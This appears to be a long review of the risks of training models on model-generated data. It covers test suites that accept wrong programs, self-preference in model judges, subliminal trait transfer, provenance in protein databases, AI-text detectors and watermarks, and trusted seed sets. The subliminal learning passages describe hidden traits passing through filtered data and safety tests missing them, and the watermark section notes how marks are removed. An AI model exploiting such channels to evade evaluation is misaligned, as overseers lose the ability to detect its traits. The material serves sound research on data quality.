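A test suite runs a program on a few inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose a program meant to find the median of a list sorts the list and returns one item from the middle. This is right for every list with an odd number of items but wrong for most lists with an even number, where the median is the average of the two middle items. If every test list has an odd number of items, the program passes, and the next model learns the mistake from an example marked as correct.

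Wrongly accepted examples do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a set of tests for model-written programs passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where half of the programs are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. On a hard task, where only 2% are correct, the figure is 29%. The tests are equally strict in both cases, but wrong programs are so common on the hard task that the 5% that pass outnumber the correct ones.

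The way developers collect programs can make this worse. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. If the developers generate the same number of programs for each task, 88% of the programs that pass are correct. If they instead keep trying each task until one program passes, every task contributes one program and only 62% are correct. The second method gives the next model more practice on hard tasks, which is presumably what the developers want, but it needs much stricter tests.

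Better tests would lower *f*, preferably tests written by people or programs independent of the model, because a model that overlooks lists with an even number of items when it writes the program may well overlook them again when it writes the tests.

### Models as judges

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers use a model to judge the answers. The judge may favor answers that resemble its own, a bias known as self-preference, and may also favor answers from closely related models.

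Suppose models A and B each answer half of their questions correctly, and the judge is a version of A. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but 50% of A's wrong answers and only 20% of B's. Of the accepted answers, 64% of A's are correct, compared with 82% of B's. The judge also accepts more answers from A, so A supplies 56% of the training data and would seem the better model to someone who looked only at the acceptance rates.

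The eigenvalue experiment shows how poorly a model can judge its own answers. Feng and colleagues had the transformer produce up to 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60% of the matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth. But the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only 19% of the time, slightly less often than when the model produced a single answer.

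However, their experiment with news summaries seems to favor self-judgment. They trained Llama-2 on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize all of the articles. Training on the generated summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 itself produced a better model than the one that wrote them. Selecting summaries with Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting them at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

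The result shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Neither model assessed whether the summaries were accurate, so the result is not evidence that a model is the best judge of its own work. Both selected text that they could easily predict. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and that the additional articles supplied new information. They recommend estimating *s* and *f* on the generator's actual output before training, which requires some answers whose quality is already known.

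### Traits that pass through correct data

A model trained on another model's output can also learn that model's tendencies, which developers sometimes want. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict compact, plausible structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Its developers added to its training data predictions from an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which usually represents such parts as long, extended loops. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that the new model learned to predict loops too and produced far fewer false structures.

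Habits can also pass between models unintentionally, through data unrelated to those habits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes answered "cat".

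The verifier formula does not protect against this. Every number list that passed the filter was correct by the filter's standard. The trait lies in slight differences in how often the teacher chooses certain numbers, which no one could detect by reading the lists one at a time.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced much of the effect to a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Hiding these positions during training mostly prevented the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction. Removing this shift while the teacher generated the data almost eliminated the effect. Adding the shift without any instruction was enough to pass on the trait.

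The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student models being closely related. In the original experiments, it didn't occur when the two came from different base models, according to Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when the two models have the same origin. Training a model on data from a related model therefore carries a risk that checking each answer does not remove.

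Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 21% with a small set of added weights, 50% with a medium one and 22% with a large one. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

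The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student learned from the number lists under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but only 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen. This makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in practice, but a safety test using the wrong prompt could miss a strong trait.

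The evidence that LoRA causes the effect comes from small open models. Cloud and colleagues had also reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that training, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies to those models.

The student's trait may differ slightly from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers 30 different favourite colours and found that students often came to prefer related colours as well. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known traits could miss related ones.

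*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method in which a teacher model with a trait scores existing examples instead of generating new ones, and the student learns from those that best match the teacher's preferences. A model used as a filter or judge might therefore pass on its own traits through text that other people or models wrote.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* looks for such traits in the student itself by comparing the changes in its weights with directions that correspond to particular words. This requires access to the weights but not to the training data. To prevent the problem, developers would need to know which model generated or selected each part of the data, and whether that model is related to the one they are about to train.

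## Provenance tracking in databases and training corpora

To keep one model's output out of another model's training data, a developer has to know which data a model made. Biological databases have recorded the origins of many of their labels for more than twenty years. With such provenance records, developers could exclude computed labels from training, curators could trace a wrong label to its source, and databases could send a correction to every copy.

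To exclude a label from the training data, a developer only has to know that a program assigned it. Tracing the label to its origin requires the identity of the source record. Correcting its copies requires links from the source record to everything copied from it, and permission to change those copies.

### What the databases record

Every label from the Gene Ontology, the standard vocabulary for protein functions, has an evidence code. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, IDA ("inferred from direct assay") means that the cited paper reports a direct test. IBA ("inferred from biological aspect of ancestor") means that curators used a family tree to work out where a function arose. Readers can trace each of these labels to the experiments behind it. IEA marks electronic annotations, which programs assign without human review and which "cannot generally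 be traced to an experimental source".

EMBL-EBI's *About GOA* reports that more than 99% of the labels in GOA, the database that supplies Gene Ontology labels to UniProt, are electronic (IEA). Each of these labels has a reference to the method and a field for the source. The source is often a rule or a protein family, so a reader can find out how the program chose the label but not which tested protein it ultimately rests on.

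UniProt's curators used to mark uncertain statements with phrases such as "by similarity". *Evidence attribution in the UniProt Knowledgebase* describes the system UniProt later introduced to link each piece of information in a record to its original source.

GenBank submitters could once mark a label only as experimental or non-experimental. The fields "experiment" and "inference" have since replaced those tags. In an example from NCBI's *Evidence Qualifiers*, a gene labelled "ribonuclease" has the inference "similar to RNA sequence, mRNA:INSD:JQ340893.1". This gives the type of match, the database, the source record and its version. The version matters because the source record may change after the label is copied. But the source is optional, according to EMBL-EBI's definition of the field. In December 2005, the databases also converted their old non-experimental tags to "non-experimental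 evidence, no additional details recorded", which doesn't help anyone trace the label.

### Links in 123 million bacterial records

Goudey and colleagues checked how well submitters had used these fields, which have been available since 2006. Of 123 million bacterial records in GenBank, 89 million (73%) had structured information about the origin of their labels. About 10% of those, or 9 million, cited a source record that had since been removed or merged with another.

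The 10% is a better measure of broken links than of missed corrections, although Goudey and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the share of records that missed one. Databases also remove records because they duplicate others, and a label copied from a duplicate may be correct. On the other hand, the count excludes sources that were corrected without being removed, and many citations lacked the version number needed to detect such corrections.

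Broken and missing links matter more when labels have passed through several records. Suppose each record has a 73% chance of citing its source, each cited source has a 90% chance of still being active, and these chances are independent. A curator could then follow 66% of single links, but only 28% of chains with three links and 12% of chains with five. Even these figures are too high, since some inference fields name only a program or a protein family. Goudey and colleagues conclude that finding the source of a GenBank label, let alone passing on a correction, is "near impossible".

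UniProt's recent removal of entries from its main knowledgebase has made some old links harder to follow. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted 125.9 million entries that last appeared there in 2025 and are now in UniParc, UniProt's sequence archive. According to Bateman and colleagues, UniParc keeps each sequence with the accession number, version and current status of its source records. A patient curator can therefore still identify the protein, but will have more trouble finding the label it had when somebody copied it.

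### Why "Putaitve" survived

In 2022, 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records still contained the misspelling "Putaitve", despite many corrections in the seven years since Promponas and colleagues reported it. It should have been one of the easiest errors to remove, because a text search finds every copy without anyone tracing who copied from whom, and the right spelling is not in dispute.

GenBank's rules explain much of this, since only submitters can change their records. GenBank and its European and Japanese partners form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC). *Nucleotide Sequence Database Policies* (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002) sets out the policy that submitting authors, not the database, are responsible for the accuracy of their records. According to an archived 2009 version of NCBI's *Submit to GenBank*, staff forward other people's corrections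 to the submitters. But the submitters may have retired or moved on to other work, and they gain little from fixing an old label.

The policy makes sense for a historical record, since an archive preserves what scientists reported so that readers of an old paper can look up the data it used. But annotation programs use the same records as a source of current knowledge.

When an INSDC record is known to be wrong and its owner can't promptly update it, staff can suppress it. Suppression removes the record from text and similarity searches where possible but keeps it available by accession number. Like blacklisting, this should stop most new copying but leaves existing copies unchanged.

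Biologists also used to be able to relabel a sequence without going through the submitters. They could publish a paper and deposit a "third party annotation", a new record with their own label for someone else's sequence. Under the conditions in NCBI's *TPA Inf*, which covers labels without direct experimental support, they could not change another submitter's sequence data or submit labels that rested only on an automated tool. The old record stayed as it was, so programs could go on copying from it. In *TPA-Exp and TPA-Inf submission types will no longer be accepted* (2024), INSDC announced that it would stop accepting new annotations of this kind in January 2025, citing the complexity of the process and changes in technology.

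NCBI can correct RefSeq records itself, so the submitters' control doesn't explain the 46 uncorrected records there. Presumably nobody thought a harmless typing error was worth correcting. A database needs someone responsible for checking labels as well as permission to correct them.

UniProt's unreviewed records are easier to correct because programs keep recomputing their labels. Curators write rules based on reviewed records, and software applies each rule to every unreviewed protein that meets its conditions. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by transferring manual GO annotations* (2015) notes that UniProt updates the results regularly. A curator who corrects a rule can therefore correct all its labels at the next update, without needing a list of the proteins that received them. UniProt's withdrawal of millions of ProtNLM names in 2023 worked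 much the same way.

### Finding sources from reused sentences

Even if nobody recorded the source of a label, readers may be able to infer it from the label's wording. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, split the comments in successive releases of UniProt into sentences and noted when each sentence entered and left each record. In a 2012 release, TrEMBL had about 26.7 million sentences but only about 8,000 distinct ones, so each distinct sentence appeared in thousands of records on average.

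The group then looked for sentences that had been removed from the record where they first appeared but remained in others. They found 8,355, of which 3,835 were still in the 2012 release. One such sentence suggested that a bacterial protein helps to make lipopolysaccharides, large molecules in the outer membrane. Curators replaced it in that protein's record with a warning that biologists had initially believed this, but the original sentence stayed in another protein's record for ten more releases, or about three years.

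Bell and colleagues examined 122 of the 8,355 sentences by hand. They estimated that about 30% of such sentences were erroneous, meaning that they did not match current knowledge, and that another 35% were merely inconsistent, for example because curators corrected the grammar in one record but not the other. This is a high yield for a method that needs no recorded provenance. But they did not classify sentences that occurred in more than 100 records, because there were too many to check, and errors in those would have spread furthest.

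The method also depends on exact copying of distinctive text. Two curators are unlikely to write the same long sentence independently, but they could easily both write "mandelate racemase". And if a language model rewords a sentence, the method can no longer link it to the original.

### Flags on AI-written summaries

Language models already reword database text in this way. InterPro, a database that sorts proteins into families, lacked descriptions for many of them. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (*InterPro*, 2024) gave GPT-4 the names and comments from a family's Swiss-Prot records and had it summarise the family's function. They released 5,491 such descriptions and later generated 3,887 complete entries, including names.

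The InterPro website puts an "AI" label next to AI-generated text, with a warning and a link to an explanation of the method. Since late 2024, users have also been able to filter entries by whether a curator has reviewed them (InterPro, 2024). Pop and colleagues cite these flags as a good example of labelling generated data.

The flags don't show how independent the sources were. InterPro's *AI-generated descriptions* reproduces the prompt for one family, which contains text from the records of a yeast, a mouse and a human protein. The mouse and human records describe the function in almost identical words, so one was probably adapted from the other. If so, GPT-4 received the same account twice, and any mistake in it would have looked like agreement between two independent sources.

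A flag can also disappear. If a curator makes only minor changes to an AI-generated InterPro entry, its label becomes "AI-generated reviewed", but after a significant update InterPro marks the entry as curated and removes the AI tag. This is reasonable for biologists, who mainly want to know whether an expert has approved the text, but less helpful to developers who want to exclude everything that began as model output. A permanent field for the origin and a separate one for the review would serve both groups.

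Blum and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's descriptions of 5,473 families. Curators preferred its answers to GPT-4's in 45.5% of comparisons, but a preference doesn't establish that the smaller model is as accurate. If one of GPT-4's descriptions turns out to be wrong, the group knows which model was trained on it.

### Which uses worked in biology

Excluding computed labels has worked best, where people have tried it. Curators of mouse genes, for example, have copied labels from the matching human or rat genes only if experiments supported them, which keeps copying chains short. But excluding electronic labels from GOA would remove more than 99% of its labels. Pop and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers routinely use evidence tags when they build training sets. The developers of DeepECTransformer evidently trained it mostly on unreviewed labels. Exclusion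 also depends on submitters tagging their data honestly, which databases can't readily verify.

Sending corrections to every copy has worked inside databases that maintain and recompute their own labels, but has mostly failed elsewhere. Tracing errors to their source has worked least well. Biologists have done it in a few cases by using an odd spelling, a distinctive sentence or extensive investigation, but seldom by following recorded links.

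### Measuring and detecting AI-written text

Web pages don't come with evidence codes, so researchers have to estimate from the text itself how much of the web is AI-written. The estimate depends heavily on what they count. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for August 2026 covers crawlable pages in general, presumably including many old ones. A developer who rejected every page with any AI-written text would lose most new pages, including many that people wrote and a model only lightly edited.

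Many detectors rely on generated text being unusually predictable to language models. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 after reporting that it identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Newer detectors are much better. In tests at the University of Chicago in 2025, the commercial detector Pangram made almost no mistakes on longer passages. These results may not hold for short, heavily edited or translated text, or for models released after the test.

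False alarms matter most when AI-written text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 1% of pages are AI-written, it flags about 6% of all pages, and 85% of those are human-written. If 24% are AI-written, it flags about 25%, and 15% of those are human-written. The detector would greatly overestimate the amount of AI-written text in an old collection but give about the right figure for today's web.

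Errors on single pages can partly cancel if the aim is only to judge a whole collection. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three properties of a collection: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. All three tend to change in a characteristic direction when models write the text. The score is

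s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where *f* holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in text from before generative AI became widespread, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. If the measurements vary independently and are 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from normal, the score is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

In small experiments, the score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when the text came from model families not used to develop the test. Setting the alarm threshold was harder because legal, clinical and computer text is naturally repetitive. A simple threshold gave four times as many false alarms as intended, but a more careful statistical procedure brought the rate close to its target. When Myakala and colleagues trained models on the contaminated text, however, they found no loss of accuracy that the contamination could explain, so it is unclear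 whether removing the text would have helped. Removing too much also had its own risk.

All these methods detect a style of writing. They can't establish whether a page is true. They also can't establish which model wrote it, which a developer worried about subliminal learning would need to know.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Google uses its own system, SynthID, in its Gemini models. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding words to give every possible next word a pseudo-random score. It draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, in which higher scores win. Someone with the key can later recalculate the scores and check whether they are unusually high.

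A simpler scheme shows why a watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage. Suppose the key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the watermark raises the share of words from the favoured half from 50% to 65%. A marked passage of 200 words will then contain about 130 favoured words, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages of that length would reach that number by chance. A marked passage of 20 words will contain about 13, and 13% of unmarked passages of that length would have at least that many.

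Watermarks can have far fewer false alarms than detectors based on writing style, and they identify the system that produced the text. But they don't help with older text or with models whose developers don't use them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. Thorough paraphrasing or translation can also remove it, so for now a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. A crawler's operator would also need access to every company's detector, because no common detector covers all the major models. Google released SynthID's code for text in 2024 and opened a detection service to early testers in 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, originally starting in August 2026.

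### Text from before 2022

Developers can avoid most of these problems by using old text. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a page that Common Crawl saved in 2021 can't contain its output. Unlike most provenance records, the archive's date doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever supplied the data. The website's owner can't change it afterwards, so it is better evidence than a date printed on the page.

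Old text contains some machine output, because spammers had long used templates and automatic translation, and a few early language models were already in use. A fixed collection also goes out of date, which is the larger drawback. The maintainer of wordfreq, a table of how often people use words in many languages, stopped updating it in 2024 because of AI-written text on the web. Its data end around 2021, so it shows little of how people have written since. A language model trained only on such text would have no information about later events, laws or software.

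Old text is also a useful standard of comparison, and Myakala and colleagues use it as one. But people's writing changes, partly because they read what models write, so a detector calibrated on text from 2021 may increasingly mistake ordinary new human writing for machine output.

### Documentation and disclosure laws

Open collections document their sources fairly well. Every record in FineWeb has a web address, a crawl date and the name of the Common Crawl snapshot it came from. From these, a developer can tell where and when the crawler found a page, but not who or what wrote it. Documentation also tends to get worse as people repackage data. Even licences, which are much easier to record than the history of each text, are often missing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text collections used for fine-tuning and found that popular hosting sites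 omitted the licence for over 70% of them.

The developers of the leading commercial models publish far less, but the law now requires some disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The official template for the summary has a section on synthetic data. California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026, including whether they used synthetic data.

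These summaries describe whole collections, so they can't be used to exclude a particular text or trace a particular mistake. GenBank's "no additional details recorded" has the same limitation. The summaries may help an outsider learn that one model was trained on another's output, which is useful for judging whether the two are likely to share errors. Like GenBank's tags, they depend on suppliers to report accurately, although a regulator can demand evidence and GenBank's staff can't.

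### From a model's error to a training document

A model's mistake wouldn't be easy to trace even with complete records of its training data. A copied database label has one source, which a link can identify. In training, each document slightly changes weights that all the other documents also change, so the model keeps no separate record of what it learned from each. Pop and colleagues describe measuring a single data point's influence as a complex problem that researchers are still working on.

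The most direct way to test whether a document caused a model's mistake is to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappears. Repeating this for billions of documents would take far too much compute, so researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate from the trained model how its answer would change if one document had been given slightly more or less weight in training. These estimates are approximate and require access to both the model and its training data.

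Measuring the effect of removing one document can be misleading, even if the measurement is exact, when many documents repeat the same error. Suppose 50 documents give the wrong name for a protein, 30 give the right one, and the model answers with the more common name. Removing any single document doesn't change the answer, so by this test each document has no influence. Changing the answer requires removing 21 of the 50 wrong documents. If all 50 copied one faulty database record, that record caused the error, but it may not be in the training data.

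Another approach is to search the training data for text that matches a model's answer. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches for answers from its Olmo models, usually within seconds. This works only because the institute publishes its training data. A match is a good clue to where a phrase came from, but the model might have given the same answer without that document.

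Some errors have no source document. If DeepECTransformer produced its false histidine kinase labels by guessing common labels, thousands of correct records contributed to those errors.

Correcting the data doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it. Even if the developers retrain the model, anyone who downloaded the old version can keep using it, and its output may already be in other training sets.

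## Trusted seed sets in databases and training corpora

Provenance records can show that a program assigned a label, but a curator who rejects that label still needs a better source. For proteins, that source is usually Swiss-Prot, the trusted seed set that UniProt uses to label many of its unreviewed proteins.

### How curators write an entry

Swiss-Prot's curators are biologists and biochemists with laboratory experience and usually doctorates. They check a protein's sequence, read selected papers in full and compare the experiments with the predictions of analysis programs. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how they choose a representative subset of papers instead of trying to read them all, giving priority to work such as functional studies of uncharacterised proteins and new 3D structures.

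The human protein SIRT5 is an example. An early test-tube study found that it removes acetyl groups, which are small chemical tags, from other proteins, and biologists accepted this for years. In late 2011, its crystal structure revealed a pocket large enough for bigger, negatively charged groups. Further tests showed that SIRT5 readily removes two of these, malonyl and succinyl. In mice without SIRT5, succinyl groups built up while the level of acetyl groups stayed the same.

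The curators used three key papers to rewrite the human and mouse entries and add modification sites to 28 entries. They left the old activity listed but warned that it may not occur in living cells. They also attached "NOT" to the corresponding Gene Ontology label to record that later experiments had refuted it. This is more useful than deleting the label, because a missing label could mean that nobody had tested the protein.

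### Rules with conditions

Curators base each UniProt rule on a group of reviewed proteins that have the same function, whereas a program that copies from the nearest match relies on one record. The rule lists the conditions that an unreviewed protein must meet to get the group's label. *UniRule* explains that these conditions normally begin with a match to a protein family. Curators can also limit the type of organism and the protein's length, or require certain amino acids at certain positions. UniRule includes the rules of HAMAP, a collection in which curators also build a statistical profile of each family.

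The curators' HAMAP rule for SIRT5's relatives labelled more than 3,000 records in TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of UniProt. One relative, from the malaria parasite, lacks the amino acids that hold malonyl and succinyl groups, and removes longer fatty acids instead. The rule therefore assigns the removal of malonyl and succinyl groups only to proteins that have those amino acids, and labels the rest with the more general term "deacylases". A program that copied labels from the nearest match could easily have given the parasite's protein the full human label.

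In early 2020, UniProt had 6,496 such rules, which labelled 53 million records, about 8,200 per rule. A mistake in a rule can therefore affect thousands of records at once, though fixing the rule corrects them all at the next release. A rule can rest on little evidence. Bateman and colleagues describe one HAMAP rule based on seven papers about four tested proteins.

Rules can also be too broad. When Rembeza and Engqvist ran HAMAP on the 1,058 sequences in EC 1.1.3.15, it did not assign the oxidase label, but it linked 685 of them to L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase, including some that had acted on a different substance, glycerol-3-phosphate, in the laboratory.

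The expert rules also covered only about 30% of UniProt's records in 2020. Many of the other records have labels from the laboratories that submitted the genomes or from rules that a program derived. Bateman and colleagues report that one recent update added 9,141 of these program-derived rules, which made about 120 million predictions for more than 20 million proteins. Curators could check only a tiny sample of these predictions.

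### Errors inside Swiss-Prot

Swiss-Prot's error rates were at or near zero in four of the six superfamilies that Schnoes and colleagues studied. One of those four, the terpene cyclases, had a rate of 4%, slightly higher than in KEGG, which relies mainly on software. A few families had quite high error rates even in Swiss-Prot. The group notes that Swiss-Prot is accurate partly because it contains a disproportionate number of well-studied proteins. Its low error rates are therefore not a fair estimate of what the same curators would achieve on a random sample of TrEMBL.

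One of the errors was P46417, the soybean glutathione transferase mislabelled as glyoxalase I. A published paper had already corrected the label and identified the real glyoxalase I gene, but the correction had not reached the Swiss-Prot entry or the matching record in NCBI's protein collection.

Sometimes the literature itself is wrong. Before 2011, a curator who read every paper on SIRT5 would still have recorded the wrong main activity. The ureidoglycolate error was also in Swiss-Prot, where it came from a curator's interpretation of an incomplete study. Poux and colleagues complain that the researchers who discovered the error published their finding without first telling the database. Errors in a seed set matter more than errors elsewhere because so many programs copy from it, which makes a quick way to report them useful. By late 2024, researchers had made 3,967 submissions through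 UniProt's form for suggesting papers and annotations, which led to updates for 3,504 proteins.

### What the 33% to 43% figure measured

Some papers give a much higher error rate for Swiss-Prot, based on an earlier study that measured something else. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) cites that study as finding that 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot's annotations were wrong, and later papers have repeated this.

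Artamonova, Frishman and colleagues (2005), in *Mining sequence annotation databanks for association patterns*, looked for labels that nearly always occur together. They took patterns that held for at least 97% of the relevant proteins, but not all of them, and examined the exceptions. In Swiss-Prot, for example, 97% of the proteins with the keyword "Lipoprotein" also had a feature marking where the lipid attaches. The group suspected that many of the other 3% were annotated incorrectly.

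Swiss-Prot's staff had already corrected 23.5% of the exceptions within three releases. An experienced annotator checked 350 of the rest and judged about a quarter to be errors, so the group estimated that 41% of all the exceptions were errors. For patterns that linked two names for the same property, about 33% of the uncorrected exceptions were errors, and including these raised the overall estimate to just over 43%.

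The percentages therefore apply only to records that the method flagged as suspicious. Suppose 1,000 proteins have one label and 980 of them also have the label that usually accompanies it. If 43% of the 20 exceptions are errors, about nine of the 1,000 records are faulty.

Most of the faults were also missing labels. Only 14% of the Swiss-Prot errors that the annotator confirmed were wrong labels, such as a yeast protein marked as binding DNA without any evidence that it does. When Artamonova and colleagues applied the method to PEDANT, a database annotated entirely by software, about 68% of the exceptions were errors, and most of those were false labels rather than missing ones.

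The method can't measure Swiss-Prot's total error rate because it misses mistakes that fit the usual patterns. For example, it would not flag a fuconate dehydratase labelled as a mandelate racemase if the entry also had all the keywords of a mandelate racemase.

Jones and colleagues made their own estimate for curated Gene Ontology labels. They measured how often similar proteins had the same labels, then deliberately corrupted known shares of the labels to see how quickly the agreement fell. For labels that curators had assigned without relying on sequence similarity, agreement was about 76%, and it fell by about 0.7 percentage points for each point of added error. If error-free labels would agree 88% of the time, the existing error rate is

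(88 − 76) / 0.71 ≈ 17%

With a second estimate of error-free agreement, the range was 13% to 18%. For labels that curators based on similarity, the estimate was 49%. That figure is uncertain because even error-free labels of this kind were expected to agree only 44% of the time, and the method counts missing labels as errors. But the difference between the two groups is large enough to suggest that a seed set should favour labels backed by experiments over those inferred from similar proteins.

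### How little of the protein world it covers

Swiss-Prot had about 0.3% as many entries as TrEMBL in 2021, according to Rembeza and Engqvist, and 0.28% as many in January 2026, by UniProt's counts. The ratio rises to about 0.41% if the 576,073 Swiss-Prot entries that UniProt listed in November 2026 are compared with the number of TrEMBL entries that Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder expected to remain after that year's cut.

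Almost none of this rise comes from new curation, since Swiss-Prot gained only 1,446 entries between January and November. The remaining proteins may even be harder to label. In *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025), the UniProt consortium expected the new selection to cover 34% more species while removing many similar proteomes of the same species. A larger share of the remaining proteins could therefore be distant from any tested protein.

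Swiss-Prot has grown by only 2.5% since early 2020. The slow growth is partly deliberate, according to a reply apparently written by Swiss-Prot staff in the forum thread *Swiss-Prot human count from the archives*. Before 2009, proteins labelled by HAMAP could enter Swiss-Prot after spot checks. Since then they have stayed in TrEMBL so that curators can concentrate on experimental evidence. Bacterial proteins make up 59% of Swiss-Prot today, but many of the older entries probably came in through HAMAP and have never been tested experimentally.

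Counting entries is a crude measure of coverage, because one tested protein can be a good guide to thousands of close relatives. A more useful measure is how far each protein is from the nearest tested one. Coverage of EC 1.1.3.15 is poor by this measure, because most of its sequences were bacterial but most of its characterised enzymes came from eukaryotes.

Rembeza and Engqvist found the same imbalance across BRENDA. They grouped near-identical sequences and compared about 5.3 million representatives with the characterised enzymes of the same class. Almost 18% had less than 25% identity with any of them. Two sequences picked at random from the same class typically have about 18% identity, so a match below 25% is hardly better than chance. Even enzymes with industrial uses had large gaps:

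| Enzyme class | Characterised proteins | Sequences with under 25% identity to any of them |
|---|---|---|
| Lipase | 141 | 55% |
| Carboxylesterase | 106 | 48% |
| Cellulase | 191 | 31% |
| Xylanase | 210 | 30% |
| Alpha-amylase | 87 | 24% |
| Cutinase | 28 | 10% |

Cutinase has the fewest characterised proteins but the best coverage, so the number of proteins tested matters less than how well they are spread. Nobody has good evidence that the distant sequences are labelled correctly, though the labels may still be correct, since unrelated proteins can catalyse the same reaction.

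The two groups' percentages don't show whether coverage has improved or declined, because the groups calculated identity differently. Goudey and colleagues found 19% of bacterial records below 35% identity. This would suggest better coverage if the methods matched, because a higher threshold should catch more sequences. However, their more sensitive method generally gave higher identity values.

Some of the gap could be closed without new experiments. Rembeza and Engqvist found that four proteins listed in EC 1.1.3.15 had other activities, and for each one they found a published study of a similar protein with that same other activity. Only one of those studies had led to a corrected entry in UniProt. They also counted about 31,000 proteins with experimental evidence in each of Swiss-Prot and BRENDA, but only 11,498 were in both. Together, the two sets contain about 50,000 proteins, though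 Swiss-Prot's evidence may show only that a protein exists.

UniProt has also tried to extend its curated labels with machine learning. About 17% of curated proteins have a marked metal-binding site, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones, so UniProt invited researchers to predict the missing sites. Bateman and colleagues report that every set of predictions contained many false positives, so good training examples evidently weren't enough to label the rest of the database reliably.

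### Small clean sets and noisy labels

Machine learning researchers have long used small trusted sets to correct larger, noisier ones. In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a method that does this with two models. They trained the first on the noisy labels and ran it on a few trusted examples to see how often it confused each class with another. They then used these rates to train the second.

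Suppose experts have verified 100 mandelate racemases and 100 fuconate dehydratases, and the first model labels 95 of the racemases and 60 of the dehydratases "mandelate racemase". If the two enzymes are equally common, that label is right only 61% of the time, and the second model can learn to treat it as weak evidence. But if experts had verified only ten dehydratases and the first model mislabeled six, the true share of dehydratases it mislabels could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With no verified dehydratases, we couldn't estimate that share at all. Like Swiss-Prot, the method therefore can't correct errors in classes that the trusted set leaves out.

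Small sets of examples have greatly changed how language models respond. In 2022, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, many with answers written by contractors, to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. A year later, Meta's LIMA project fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people often liked its answers as much as those of much more heavily trained systems. The LIMA paper argues that the model had already learned nearly all its knowledge from ordinary text, and that the examples mainly taught it how to answer. If so, a small set can change a model's style but will not correct thousands of false facts that the examples never mention.

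In 2025, Amin and colleagues studied how much good data a model needs to keep improving when it trains on its own checked output. They drew on boosting, an older technique that combines many weak classifiers, each trained to focus on the mistakes of those before it. They proved that a model can converge to the best possible performance even if almost all the outside data is poor, as long as some of it is good wherever the model still fails.

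Suppose a model fails on 40% of questions, and in each round an outside source supplies correct answers to a tenth of those it still gets wrong. If the model learns them all and forgets nothing, it fails on 14% after ten rounds and 2% after thirty. But if the source has no answers for half of the original failures, the failure rate never falls below 20%. A little good data is therefore enough only if it covers the questions the model gets wrong. Amin and colleagues also found in experiments that performance improved when they focused their labelling on the hardest examples.

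### Expert-written data and the cases where models fail
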